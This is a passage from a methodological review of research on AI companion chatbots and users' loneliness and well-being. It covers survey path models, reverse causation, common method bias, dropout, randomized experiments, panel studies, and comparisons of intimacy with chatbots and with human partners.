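Researchers have to calculate the margin for an indirect effect separately. They often use bootstrapping, in which software draws many new samples from the original respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculates the product for each sample. Marriott and Pitardi used 1,000 samples. If every coefficient in the invented example had a margin of 0.08, the margin would be roughly 0.02 for the indirect effect of warmth and roughly 0.03 for that of emotional abilities. Researchers could then distinguish each effect from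 zero, but they could not tell which was larger.

These margins of error cover only chance variation in who answered. They don't account for mistaking the direction of cause and effect or for a sample that differs from the users of interest, and a cross-sectional survey can have both problems.

### Reversed cause

Users who already feel well may see their companion as warmer, and those who feel low may be quicker to resent the company's power. The software cannot detect this, because reversing every arrow in a simple chain from warmth to well-being gives a model that implies the same correlations and fits the data equally well. The "good fit" of Marriott and Pitardi's model means only that its arrows were compatible with the survey answers.

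The causal direction researchers choose for a model can therefore look like a finding. Ciriello, Gal and colleagues (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions and tested a model in which loneliness leads to intimacy with a companion, but they cautioned that cross-sectional data limit causal conclusions. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users and built a model that accounts for about half of the variation in loneliness. That is a large share, but it does not show whether chatbot use affects loneliness or loneliness affects chatbot use.

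The same ambiguity affects a finding in Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), which covers research on Character.AI. Users with few offline contacts who sought emotional support from chatbots had lower well-being. The chatbots may have made these users feel worse, or the users may have sought support because they already felt bad.

A causal claim is open to doubt when the reverse sounds just as plausible. Marriott and Pitardi write that addiction can reduce well-being and that perceived benefits can cause addiction, but their model includes only the effect of well-being on addiction. They describe their research as a "snapshot in time" and recommend studies that follow users for longer.

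A panel study would help, because researchers survey the same people several times. They can then test whether perceived warmth in January predicts a change in well-being by June, and whether well-being in January predicts a change in perceived warmth. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article for the app maker Veisund, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. If that is right, a model in which only one of the two affects the other is wrong.

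An experiment would establish the direction of cause and effect more firmly. Researchers would randomly assign people to warmer or cooler versions of a companion and measure their well-being afterwards. Random assignment would prevent users' earlier well-being from influencing which version they got.

### A shared third cause

Two scores can also rise together because something else affects both. A person who trusts others easily may find a companion warm and also have good friends who keep her happy. If trust affected each score with a coefficient of 0.5 (another invented number), warmth and well-being would have a correlation of 0.25 even if neither affected the other.

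This problem sometimes shows up when a link shrinks after researchers account for another factor. In Marriott and Pitardi's survey, warmth and well-being had a correlation of 0.488, but the direct coefficient was 0.072 and not statistically significant in the path model, which also included the strength of the relationship and the other characteristics.

Despite this result, warmth may improve well-being indirectly by strengthening the relationship. Marriott and Pitardi treated warmth and relationship strength as separate influences, so their model could not estimate this indirect effect. Abboud and colleagues modelled dependence as a step between warmth and well-being. The two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about warmth even if participants gave quite similar answers.

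Researchers can adjust only for what they measure. Marriott and Pitardi checked age, gender and type of app and found that none of them changed the results, but they did not test trust or the number of close friends. A panel study that compares each person with herself over time can rule out the effects of stable differences between people, such as a trusting temperament, but it cannot so easily rule out the effects of a bereavement or a new job between two questionnaires. Random assignment deals with all of these because it makes the groups alike on average, even in ways researchers did not measure.

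### One questionnaire for everything

When the same person rates the companion, the relationship and her own well-being within a few minutes, some of the agreement between the scores may come from the way she answers. She may tend to agree with any statement, be in a good mood that day, or like the app and rate everything about it highly. Researchers call this common method bias.

Marriott and Pitardi tested for this bias in two ways. They found that a single factor could explain 28.5% of the variation in all the answers, and that a shared factor added to their model accounted for 30%. They judged the bias unlikely because both figures were below the usual limit of 50%. That limit is generous, since a shared influence that accounts for 30% of the variation in each of two answers would by itself give them a correlation of 0.30, more than most of the coefficients in the model. Some of the shared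 variation may be real, because warm companions and strong relationships may go together, but the tests do not rule out the bias.

Abboud and colleagues found that some scores fell as others rose. If people had simply agreed with everything, all the scores would have risen together. It is harder to rule out that general feelings about the app influenced the answers. A satisfied user might describe a warm companion and a good life, while an annoyed one might complain about the company and feel worse. That would explain much of the pattern, but it doesn't fit the result for emotional abilities well, because a satisfied user should rate those highly too. This surprising result is therefore less likely to be a product of mood.

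A better design would take the measurements from different sources or at different times. Usage records could show how often respondents talk to the companion, and a friend could report how they seem to be doing. Respondents could also rate the companion one week and their well-being the next, which would at least keep one day's mood from affecting both ratings. Marriott and Pitardi recommend that future studies use data from the apps themselves.

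### Users who have left

A survey of people who talk to Replika companions misses those who have stopped. If people leave when they have better options, those who remain will tend to be the ones who depend on the app. The missing people might include some who got bored, found a partner or were hurt by an update. The survey could make companions look better or worse than they are, depending on which reason for leaving is most common.

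When people quit, their absence can even create a link among the remaining users that does not exist among users as a whole. Suppose warmth has no effect on well-being, but people keep using a companion only if it is warm or they have nobody else. Those who stay with a cold companion will mostly be people with nobody else, who are likely to be less happy. Among the remaining users, warm companions will then go with higher well-being, as Abboud and colleagues found.

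A rough check is to compare new users with people who have had a companion for years. If the link between warmth and well-being is much stronger among the long-term users, people quitting the app may be part of the reason. Marriott and Pitardi suggest that future studies account for length of use. They required only that participants had some experience with such an app, so their sample may include people who had stopped using it.

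Researchers can sometimes reach people just as a companionship ends. According to Scientific American, the communication researcher Jaime Banks saw online discussion that the Soulmate app was about to close and got ethics approval within about 24 hours to study its users. That approach includes people a later survey would probably miss, but they lost their companions because the app closed, and people who choose to leave may feel quite differently. To cover both groups, researchers would need to recruit people when they install an app and keep questioning them after they delete it.

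## Whether a warm, always available companion improves well-being

Abboud and colleagues link a companion's warmth and availability to better well-being, but testing whether the companion causes the benefit requires experiments or studies that follow people over time. Such research so far suggests that a conversation with a companion makes people feel less lonely for a while, with little sign that the relief builds up over weeks. In the largest experiment, people who had personal conversations with AI for a month ended up lonelier than those who carried on as usual.

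### Relief after 15 minutes

The strongest evidence in favour of AI companions comes from very short experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people recruited through a website for paid online tasks to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
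|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Chatting with an AI companion they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Talking to the companion reduced loneliness by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and talking to another person reduced it by almost exactly as much. That person was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the result does not show that a chatbot reduces loneliness as much as a friend would. The drop in loneliness among people who watched YouTube could be due to chance, but that group had only 37 people, so the experiment was a weak test of whether companions reduce loneliness more than videos do.

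Loneliness fell most among people who believed the chatbot was human. However, the researchers excluded the 63% who saw through the deception, so this group was no longer randomly assigned, and its members had been the loneliest to begin with.

In a longer experiment, 314 people completed a 15-minute session every day for a week with a companion that remembered earlier conversations. A control group of 362 only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Average loneliness in the companion group was 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. The scores after sessions were lower than the control group's overall, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days.

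The control group also became less lonely over the week, by about 1.4 points a day, compared with about 0.9 in the companion group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the daily questions caring. The companion gave people a similar lift each day, but their loneliness fell no faster over the week than that of people who only filled in a questionnaire.

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a review of research with older people, includes ten studies that measured loneliness before and after participants used a conversational agent. Loneliness did not worsen in any of them, and the improvements ranged from almost nothing to nearly one standard deviation. These comparisons had no control group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the agent, because researchers were taking an interest in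 the participants.

### Feeling heard and emotional skill

De Freitas and colleagues also compared three chatbots that ran on the same model, GPT-4, with different instructions. One was a caring companion, one was a formal assistant that gave no emotional responses, and one was a basic chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Among 1,381 people who each spent 15 minutes with one of them, loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and barely changed with the basic chatbot. A further experiment with 713 people measured loneliness only after the conversation, in case asking about it beforehand had influenced the result. Companion users scored 25.6, and basic chatbot users scored 36.9.

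Almost nothing differed except the instructions, so the companion's manner probably caused most of the extra relief. This is the best causal evidence for Abboud and colleagues' finding on warmth, though it covers only 15 minutes.

The researchers think the companion reduced loneliness by making people "feel heard", meaning that they felt it understood them and responded with attention, empathy and respect. On a 100-point scale, the companion scored 70.6 for this and the assistant 24.9. In a path model comparing the two, the indirect effect on the reduction in loneliness was 6.1 points through feeling heard and 2.7 points through the chatbot's performance, such as keeping track of the conversation. However, participants rated how heard they felt at the same time as their loneliness, so those who had cheered up may have rated the chatbot more highly.

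"Feeling heard" is hard to classify as either warmth or emotional ability. One statement that participants rated, "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", sounds more like emotional ability. In these experiments that quality was associated with relief, whereas Abboud and colleagues connect emotional ability with unequal power and lower well-being. Both could be right, because a 15-minute session with a researcher's chatbot leaves little time to become attached and gives no company lasting control over the relationship.

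Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria tested the effect of a chatbot's emotional intelligence more directly in two experiments, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*. They asked 167 university students to read a scenario about using a chatbot with either high or low emotional intelligence. Students who imagined the more emotionally intelligent chatbot reported better psychological well-being, such as more positive emotion and self-esteem, but worse social well-being, meaning their ties to the people around them. Closeness to the chatbot appeared to explain both results.

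In the second experiment, 350 students imagined either a text chat or a chatbot that appeared beside them in the room through augmented reality. The augmented-reality version made both the gains and the losses larger. Petrova does not say how large any of these effects were.

These results suggest how a chatbot's emotional skill could comfort users and still harm them, but no one in the experiments used a companion or saw less of a friend. The students were in effect predicting how they would feel. The more skilful chatbot also used kinder language and emoticons, so the researchers could not separate the effect of emotional skill from that of warmth.

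### Two weeks with a supportive chatbot

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether repeated conversations reduce loneliness for longer. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). One group texted another first-year student they did not know, one chatted with "Sam", a chatbot instructed to act as a caring friend, and one wrote a single sentence in a journal. The students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and on day 15.

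Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the first drop was statistically significant. But students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after writing in a journal.

The amount of conversation cannot explain the difference. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students sent or received an average of eight to ten messages a day whether their partner was a person or a chatbot. A lack of empathy cannot explain it either, since Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the students' did. Li suggests that people also need to give support, and the students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. A simpler possibility is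 that a fellow student can become a friend, and a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end.

The comparison slightly favoured the human partners because each pair met briefly in person before the texting began. Most of the students were also not very lonely at the start. Dunn points out that students have many opportunities to meet people and that a companion might be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly adult.

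The equal results for Sam and the journal seem to conflict with earlier work. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a finding by De Freitas and colleagues that a companion relieved loneliness more than journaling did. The timing of the questions probably explains much of the disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they were immediately after a conversation, whereas Li and colleagues asked at the end of two weeks. Students who felt better after each chat with Sam could still be about as lonely on day 15 as on day 1.

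### A month of conversations

Two trials from 2025 found no clear overall effect of chatbot use on loneliness, though only one could test for it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

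An engaging voice did not noticeably help or harm users. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one was better than not using one. People who used it more each day were lonelier and socialised less, but because they chose how much to use it, their loneliness could have led to the heavy use.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a control group and found that companion use had no significant overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. But people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way reported more impact on their relationships with family and friends. Some users can be affected more strongly even when the average effect is close to zero, and people who choose Replika may well be among those affected most.

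The French economists Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, ran a much larger experiment. It had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The economists instructed half of them to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest continued as usual. By the end, the first group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone, although they rated the conversations as pleasant.

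In their plan for the experiment, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget and colleagues gave reasons to expect either result. Talking through a worry with an AI might help someone cope and make it easier to see friends, or it might encourage brooding and take the place of friends. The results fit the pessimistic account, but they do not show that brooding was the cause.

The effect may be very small. Fréget and colleagues planned for 8,000 people to finish the experiment, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small for an individual to notice. Their abstract gives the direction of each result but not its size.

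The control group also leaves some doubt about the cause. People who talked to AI thought about their personal lives every day, which the control group did not have to do. A third group that wrote about personal matters without AI would have shown whether reflection alone made people feel worse. Li's students did not become lonelier from journaling, but they wrote only one sentence a day.

### Two weeks without AI

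In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to have a browser extension block more than 30 AI services for either two weeks or one day.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. The difference was 0.16 among those who answered the final survey, two weeks after the experiment ended. The two-week group also saw more people face to face and felt more socially supported. Their emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly.

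These participants were not typical companion users. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the participants' conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. During the two weeks, some of them asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead, so a general assistant might make people slightly lonelier by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone else. If so, part of the harm in the French experiment might have been unrelated to companionship.

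Participants knew they were giving up AI, so some may have made a point of seeing friends. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the blocking period ended, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to abstain for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who relied on AI most.

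### Replika users before and after they joined the forum

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed people who had chosen Replika, which none of these experiments did. They identified 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the Replika forum. They then compared everything each person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in any Replika forum.

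Users' lives might have changed over those two years anyway, so the researchers used three comparison groups to estimate what would have happened without Replika. One group posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, another posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third did not post about AI.

The researchers then matched the groups to make them more alike at the start. Software used each person's earlier posts to estimate how likely they were to be in the Replika group, based on how often they posted, the words they used and signs of problems such as depression or loneliness. The researchers sorted people into bands with similar probabilities and compared Replika users with others in the same band. They dropped people who had no close equivalents, which left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

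The last step was difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

Effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

In an invented example, the share of posts expressing loneliness rises from 2.0% to 2.3% among Replika users and falls from 2.0% to 1.8% in the comparison group. The estimated effect is 0.3 − (−0.2), or 0.5 percentage points. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups and anything that affected both equally. This works only if the groups would have changed in the same way had the Replika users never started using the app.

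All the results in this table are statistically significant. The figures appear to be percentage points.

| Language in posts | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with people not posting about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Focus on other people | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.76 |

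Yuan and colleagues describe the effects as mixed because they regard the greater focus on other people as a good sign. The results for loneliness and suicidal thoughts are plainly unfavourable to Replika, although lonely language hardly increased among its users. It rose by an average of 0.03, while it fell by between 0.30 and 0.47 in the comparison groups. Suicidal language did rise among Replika users, by 0.12, and fell in all three comparison groups.

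Something other than Replika may still have caused these differences. For example, a break-up might lead someone to download a companion and also change what they write. Neither matching nor difference-in-differences can remove the effect of an event just before the starting date. That date is when someone first wrote in a Replika forum, which may be long after they first used the app. Some users may have joined a forum in distress after Luka changed their companions in 2023.

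The loneliness measure adds further uncertainty. The software used to detect lonely posts was about 90% accurate in tests, but it can still wrongly flag many posts when lonely ones are rare. If 20 posts in 1,000 express loneliness and the software classifies 90% of both lonely and other posts correctly, it will correctly flag 18 posts and wrongly flag 98. These errors would mostly cancel out between groups, unless posts about a beloved companion are especially likely to resemble lonely ones.

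Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps. Many valued being able to talk at any hour, and some described relying on their companions too much or withdrawing from other people. These accounts fit Abboud and colleagues' view that one person can experience both the benefits and the harms.

### Which comes first, loneliness or use

The year-long study of more than 2,000 adults that Moen described is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, they surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times, and the effect of chatbot use on emotional isolation appeared four months later.

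Moen reported that chatbot use and loneliness each predicted the other when the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is thus stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonely.

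Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small, and cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives could cause both. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for patterns without committing to a particular test in advance.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The 439 included 108 people who had stopped using the app, a group that surveys of current users miss. Intensity of use at the start did not directly predict later well-being. But people who used the app intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued use was associated with less time spent with other people and lower well-being.

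The indirect link between chatbot use and well-being through time spent with other people was very weak. Using chatbots one standard deviation more intensively was associated with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this link. Zhang and colleagues measured continued use, time with other people and well-being all in the second survey, so they could not tell which came first. People who were already seeing less of their friends might have kept using the app for that reason.

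*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a shorter study, had a more favourable result. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second of three surveys were less lonely in the third. However, feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which predicted more loneliness. A model meant to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students did not produce a usable result, so even the order of events is uncertain.

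### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is about how long the relief lasts. De Freitas and colleagues and Fréget and colleagues both used a three-question version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, but one team asked how lonely people felt at that moment and the other asked how often they felt lonely. A companion could make someone feel better for an hour every evening without changing how often they report feeling lonely. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are fine for someone starving with nothing else to eat but a poor substitute for better food.

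A companion's effect also depends on what the user would otherwise do. In these experiments, a companion did better than sitting alone, about as well as writing a sentence in a journal, and worse than texting another student for two weeks. Interdependence theory likewise measures dependence against a person's best alternative. For a Replika user awake at three in the morning, the alternative may be lying alone with her thoughts, and the companion may help. If she would otherwise have called her sister, using the companion may leave her worse off.

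Different aspects of well-being can also change in different ways. Students in Gupta and colleagues' study expected to feel better in themselves but worse in their relationships, while participants in Zhao and colleagues' study became less lonely but not noticeably happier.

Most experiments also give a chatbot to people who did not ask for one. Replika users have chosen the app, designed a character and perhaps talked to it for years, so they may benefit more than a student who talks to Sam for course credit or pay, and may also have more to lose. The closest test would be to ask a random half of existing users to pause for a few weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users. The users who depended most on their companions would probably refuse, and researchers would have good reason not to press them.

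The effect of constant availability on well-being is almost untested. De Freitas and colleagues showed that a caring manner matters by changing only the chatbot's instructions, but no comparable experiment has varied when people can use a companion. In their week-long study, participants could enter the chat only on the designated day and spent 15 minutes there. Researchers could give some people a companion at all hours and others the same companion for an hour each evening. If constant access helps, the first group should do better, but if it mainly replaces time with other people, the second group should.

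## How intimacy with a chatbot compares with intimacy between people

Masterson, Ye and Robert (2026) of the University of Michigan found that people in relationships with chatbots reported about as much emotional and intellectual intimacy as people with human partners. But while people who felt emotionally closer to a human partner were less lonely, those who felt closer to a chatbot were lonelier, at least before the researchers accounted for support from other people.

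### Five kinds of intimacy

Psychologists often describe intimacy as a process in which one person reveals something personal, the other responds, and the first judges whether the response showed understanding, validation and care. Because intimacy in this model depends on how the response seems to the person who opened up, someone can feel it with a chatbot even if the chatbot feels nothing. *The Imitation of Intimacy* (Masterson, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of chatbot relationships, used this model.

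Researchers also distinguish several kinds of intimacy:

- Emotional intimacy is sharing feelings and feeling understood.
- Intellectual intimacy is exchanging ideas and opinions.
- Sexual intimacy covers sex and physical affection.
- Social intimacy means having friends in common and a place in each other's social life.
- Recreational intimacy comes from shared activities, such as cooking or going to a match.

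Conversation is enough for emotional and intellectual intimacy, so a chatbot can offer both. It can offer sexual role-play but not touch, and it can play a word game but not go for a walk. It also can't introduce the user to friends, as a human partner often does, and that may matter a good deal for loneliness. A single question about how close users feel to their chatbot would not capture these differences.

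### Chatbots compared with human partners

Masterson, Ye and Robert surveyed 463 US adults, of whom 155 were in a relationship with a chatbot, 153 in a long-distance relationship with a person and 155 in an in-person one. Their study is separate from the one by Abboud and colleagues, which covered only Replika users, though the press reported both in November 2026.

The long-distance group makes the comparison fairer. Long-distance couples also depend on screens and rarely touch, so physical absence would not be the obvious explanation for any difference between them and chatbot users.

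All three groups gave similar ratings for emotional and intellectual intimacy. A survey with about 155 people in each group has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation, so a large gap is unlikely, but the survey could have missed a small one.

Similar ratings also do not prove that the relationships are similar, because people judge a relationship against what they expect from it. Someone who expects little from software might give a chatbot six out of seven for a reply but give a spouse four for the same reply.

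In the earlier study, Masterson and colleagues got a slightly different result. They recruited 50 people for each kind of relationship and measured intimacy on a seven-point scale. Chatbot users averaged 5.70, compared with 6.16 for long-distance couples and 6.18 for in-person ones, a statistically significant difference. Part of the gap may be because the scale included how much the partner disclosed, and a chatbot has no life of its own to disclose.

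Satisfaction with the relationship did not differ detectably between the chatbot and human groups. People who felt more intimacy were more satisfied (a coefficient of 0.56), and this link was about as strong with chatbots as with people. But with 50 people per group, a study would often miss even a moderate difference. Participants also had to confirm that their relationship was intimate to take part, which excluded people who had tried a chatbot without becoming intimate with it, so the results don't show how often chatbot relationships become intimate.

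In their written answers, 27 of the 50 chatbot users wanted the relationship to become physical in some way. One hoped that the chatbot could "follow me around in real life". These users seem to have missed the shared activities that conversation cannot supply. Only the chatbot users brought up privacy unprompted. They saw it as an advantage, and none mentioned that the company might be collecting their data.

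Closeness also depends on what people believe about their partner. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than people did, but only when it was labelled as human. Companion users know they are talking to a machine and feel close to it anyway. They may mind the difference less than other people do, or they may have stopped minding after months of conversation.

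### Why social support changes the result

In both human groups, greater emotional intimacy was associated with less loneliness. Among chatbot users, greater intimacy was associated with more loneliness, but this link did not hold once the researchers accounted for social support, the help and care a person can expect from other people.

Accounting for social support in effect means comparing chatbot users with similar amounts of support. In this invented example, 200 chatbot users rate their loneliness from 1 to 7.

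| Support from other people | Users very intimate with the chatbot | Users less intimate with it | Average loneliness in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80 | 20 | 6 |
| Plenty | 20 | 80 | 3 |

The 100 very intimate users have an average loneliness of 5.4, compared with 3.6 for the other 100. The whole gap arises because people with little support are more likely to become intimate with a chatbot. Among users with little support, the very intimate ones are no lonelier than the rest, and the same is true among users with plenty of support, so the gap isn't evidence that intimacy with a chatbot is harmful.

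These figures fit two explanations. The more obvious is that people without much support are already lonely and turn to a chatbot for that reason, in which case the chatbot is not to blame. The other is that intimacy with a chatbot leads people to neglect their friends, so they lose support and become lonelier. Adjusting for support would then hide the chatbot's harm, because the harm comes through that loss of support.

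A survey that questions people once cannot distinguish these explanations. Folk and Dunn's year-long study gives more support to the first.

Another problem is that asking people whether they have anyone to turn to is much like asking whether they are lonely. If the two questionnaires overlap this much, adjusting for one leaves little variation in the other for intimacy to explain.

In the survey of Replika users, too, the benefit that Abboud and colleagues associate with "positive" dependence might look larger or smaller among users who have similar support from other people.

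### Companionship on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, studied 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. The number matches the 1,131 posts in the Replika study by coincidence. In the final version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, they also analysed 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 of the participants.

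Participants had to have used the app for over a month and talked to at least three characters. Replika users have one lasting companion, so the two groups may want different things.

The researchers identified companionship in three ways, each of which gave a different estimate of how common it was. They measured well-being as the average of six answers, about life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

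| Sign of companionship use | How common it was | Link with well-being |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose it as the main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of users | −0.48 |
| The user described the chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% of users | −0.32 |
| A language model classified donated sessions as companionship | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 |

All three links are statistically significant after adjustment for how intensively people used chatbots. The largest is about as large as the link between being single and well-being (−0.47) in the same model.

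The figures for the donated chats should be treated with some caution. Zhang and colleagues also report that 47.8% of donors who had not chosen companionship as their main use had at least one such conversation. The two figures cannot both be right unless nearly all the donors had chosen companionship.

Role-play also makes the chats harder to interpret, because a user can write a love scene without being in love with the chatbot. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0% of sessions, and one example in the supplement is a story about a prince and a goblin girl who have swapped bodies.

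People who used chatbots more intensively generally had higher well-being, unless they mainly wanted companionship. Each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with well-being 0.30 higher among other users, but with practically no difference (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01) among those mainly seeking companionship. In that group, heavy users were therefore no worse off than light users.

The intensity scale may have produced some of that apparent benefit. One of its seven items, according to the study's supplement, was "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots". People who feel good about themselves may agree with that more readily, however much they use the app.

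The contrast was sharper for self-disclosure, the willingness to reveal personal thoughts and feelings. Among users not seeking companionship, those who disclosed more had slightly higher well-being (0.08). Among those seeking companionship, users who disclosed more had lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Between people, disclosure usually goes with closeness and better well-being.

Some users may have told the chatbot more because they were already distressed, which could help explain the difference. Emotional distress appeared in 60.8% of the conversations with the most personal disclosures, and suicidal thoughts appeared in 18.0%.

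Both contrasts use data from the roughly 133 people who named companionship as their main use. Neither was significant when the researchers relied on users' own descriptions of the relationship. With the donated chats, the contrast for intensity was not significant, and the model for disclosure produced no result.

People with lower well-being and people who disclosed more were also more likely to donate their chats. The researchers corrected for differences in age, gender, relationship status and length of use, but not for well-being or disclosure.

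### Who becomes intimate with a companion

Character.AI users with fewer close friends and relatives disclosed more to chatbots. They were also slightly more likely to name companionship as their main use, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in network size. Single people were slightly less likely to name companionship than people in relationships, so companions also attract people with partners.

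In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) examined intimacy itself among 277 active users of AI companions. With Luka's permission and support, they recruited mainly in Replika communities, so their participants more closely match those in the new study. More than half talked to their companion several times a day. Asked to pick every description that applied, 35% called the companion a friend, 26% a romantic partner and 23% a sexual partner.

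Lonelier users felt more intimate with their companions, but only slightly (0.134). Age mattered more (0.270), and older users reported more intimacy than equally lonely younger ones. The average participant was 37, so this is weak evidence about the very old.

The effect of loneliness on intimacy also depended on attachment style, a person's usual way of handling closeness in romantic relationships. Secure people are comfortable with closeness, avoidant people keep their distance, anxious people fear rejection and want constant reassurance, and ambivalent people both want closeness and fear it. Ciriello and colleagues estimated the link separately for each style.

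| Attachment style | Share of users | Link between loneliness and intimacy | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 55.2% | −0.174 | No |
| Avoidant | 10.1% | 0.374 | Yes |
| Anxious | 18.1% | 0.097 | No |
| Ambivalent | 16.6% | 0.262 | Yes |

The result for avoidant users is surprising because such people usually hold back from intimacy. Ciriello and colleagues suggest that a chatbot feels safer to them because they can control it and it will not reject them. This explanation is plausible, but the group contains only about 28 people, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.69.

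Ciriello and colleagues also write that loneliness goes with less intimacy among secure users, but this result was not significant in either of their analyses. The safer conclusion is that lonely secure users were no more intimate with their companions than other secure users.

How the study sorted users is also unclear. The paper describes splitting the scores at the median, which should put about half of the users in the high-avoidance group. Only 27% ended up there, so the cutoff may have been the midpoint of the scale instead. The choice of cutoff affects which users count as secure.

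If the pattern is right, loneliness is most likely to lead to intimacy with an AI companion among people who find human closeness difficult. For them, a companion might be practice for a human relationship or a way to avoid one, but the survey cannot show which.

### Do companions favour people who already have friends?

In "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (September 2026), Zhang Qiyang of Singapore Management University and two colleagues argue that the benefits and risks of companions fall unequally, a pattern they call a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes their work as a framework built on existing evidence. They argue that people with strong families and friendships use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation, while isolated people use them as a substitute for human contact and may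 lose social skills through lack of practice.

The phrase comes from research on the early internet. According to SmarterArticles, a team led by the psychologist Robert Kraut reported in 1998 that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. By 2002 most of that effect had faded. In a second group of users, however, internet use predicted better outcomes for people with more social support and worse outcomes for those with less. Kraut also worked on the Character.AI study.

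That study partly tests whether companionship use benefits well-connected people and harms isolated ones. If it does, the link between companionship use and low well-being should be stronger among people with few close contacts. The link was slightly stronger in that group, but the difference (0.07) was not significant, and a statistical comparison favoured a model with no difference by about 6.5 to 1. Given the margin of error, a moderate difference remains possible.

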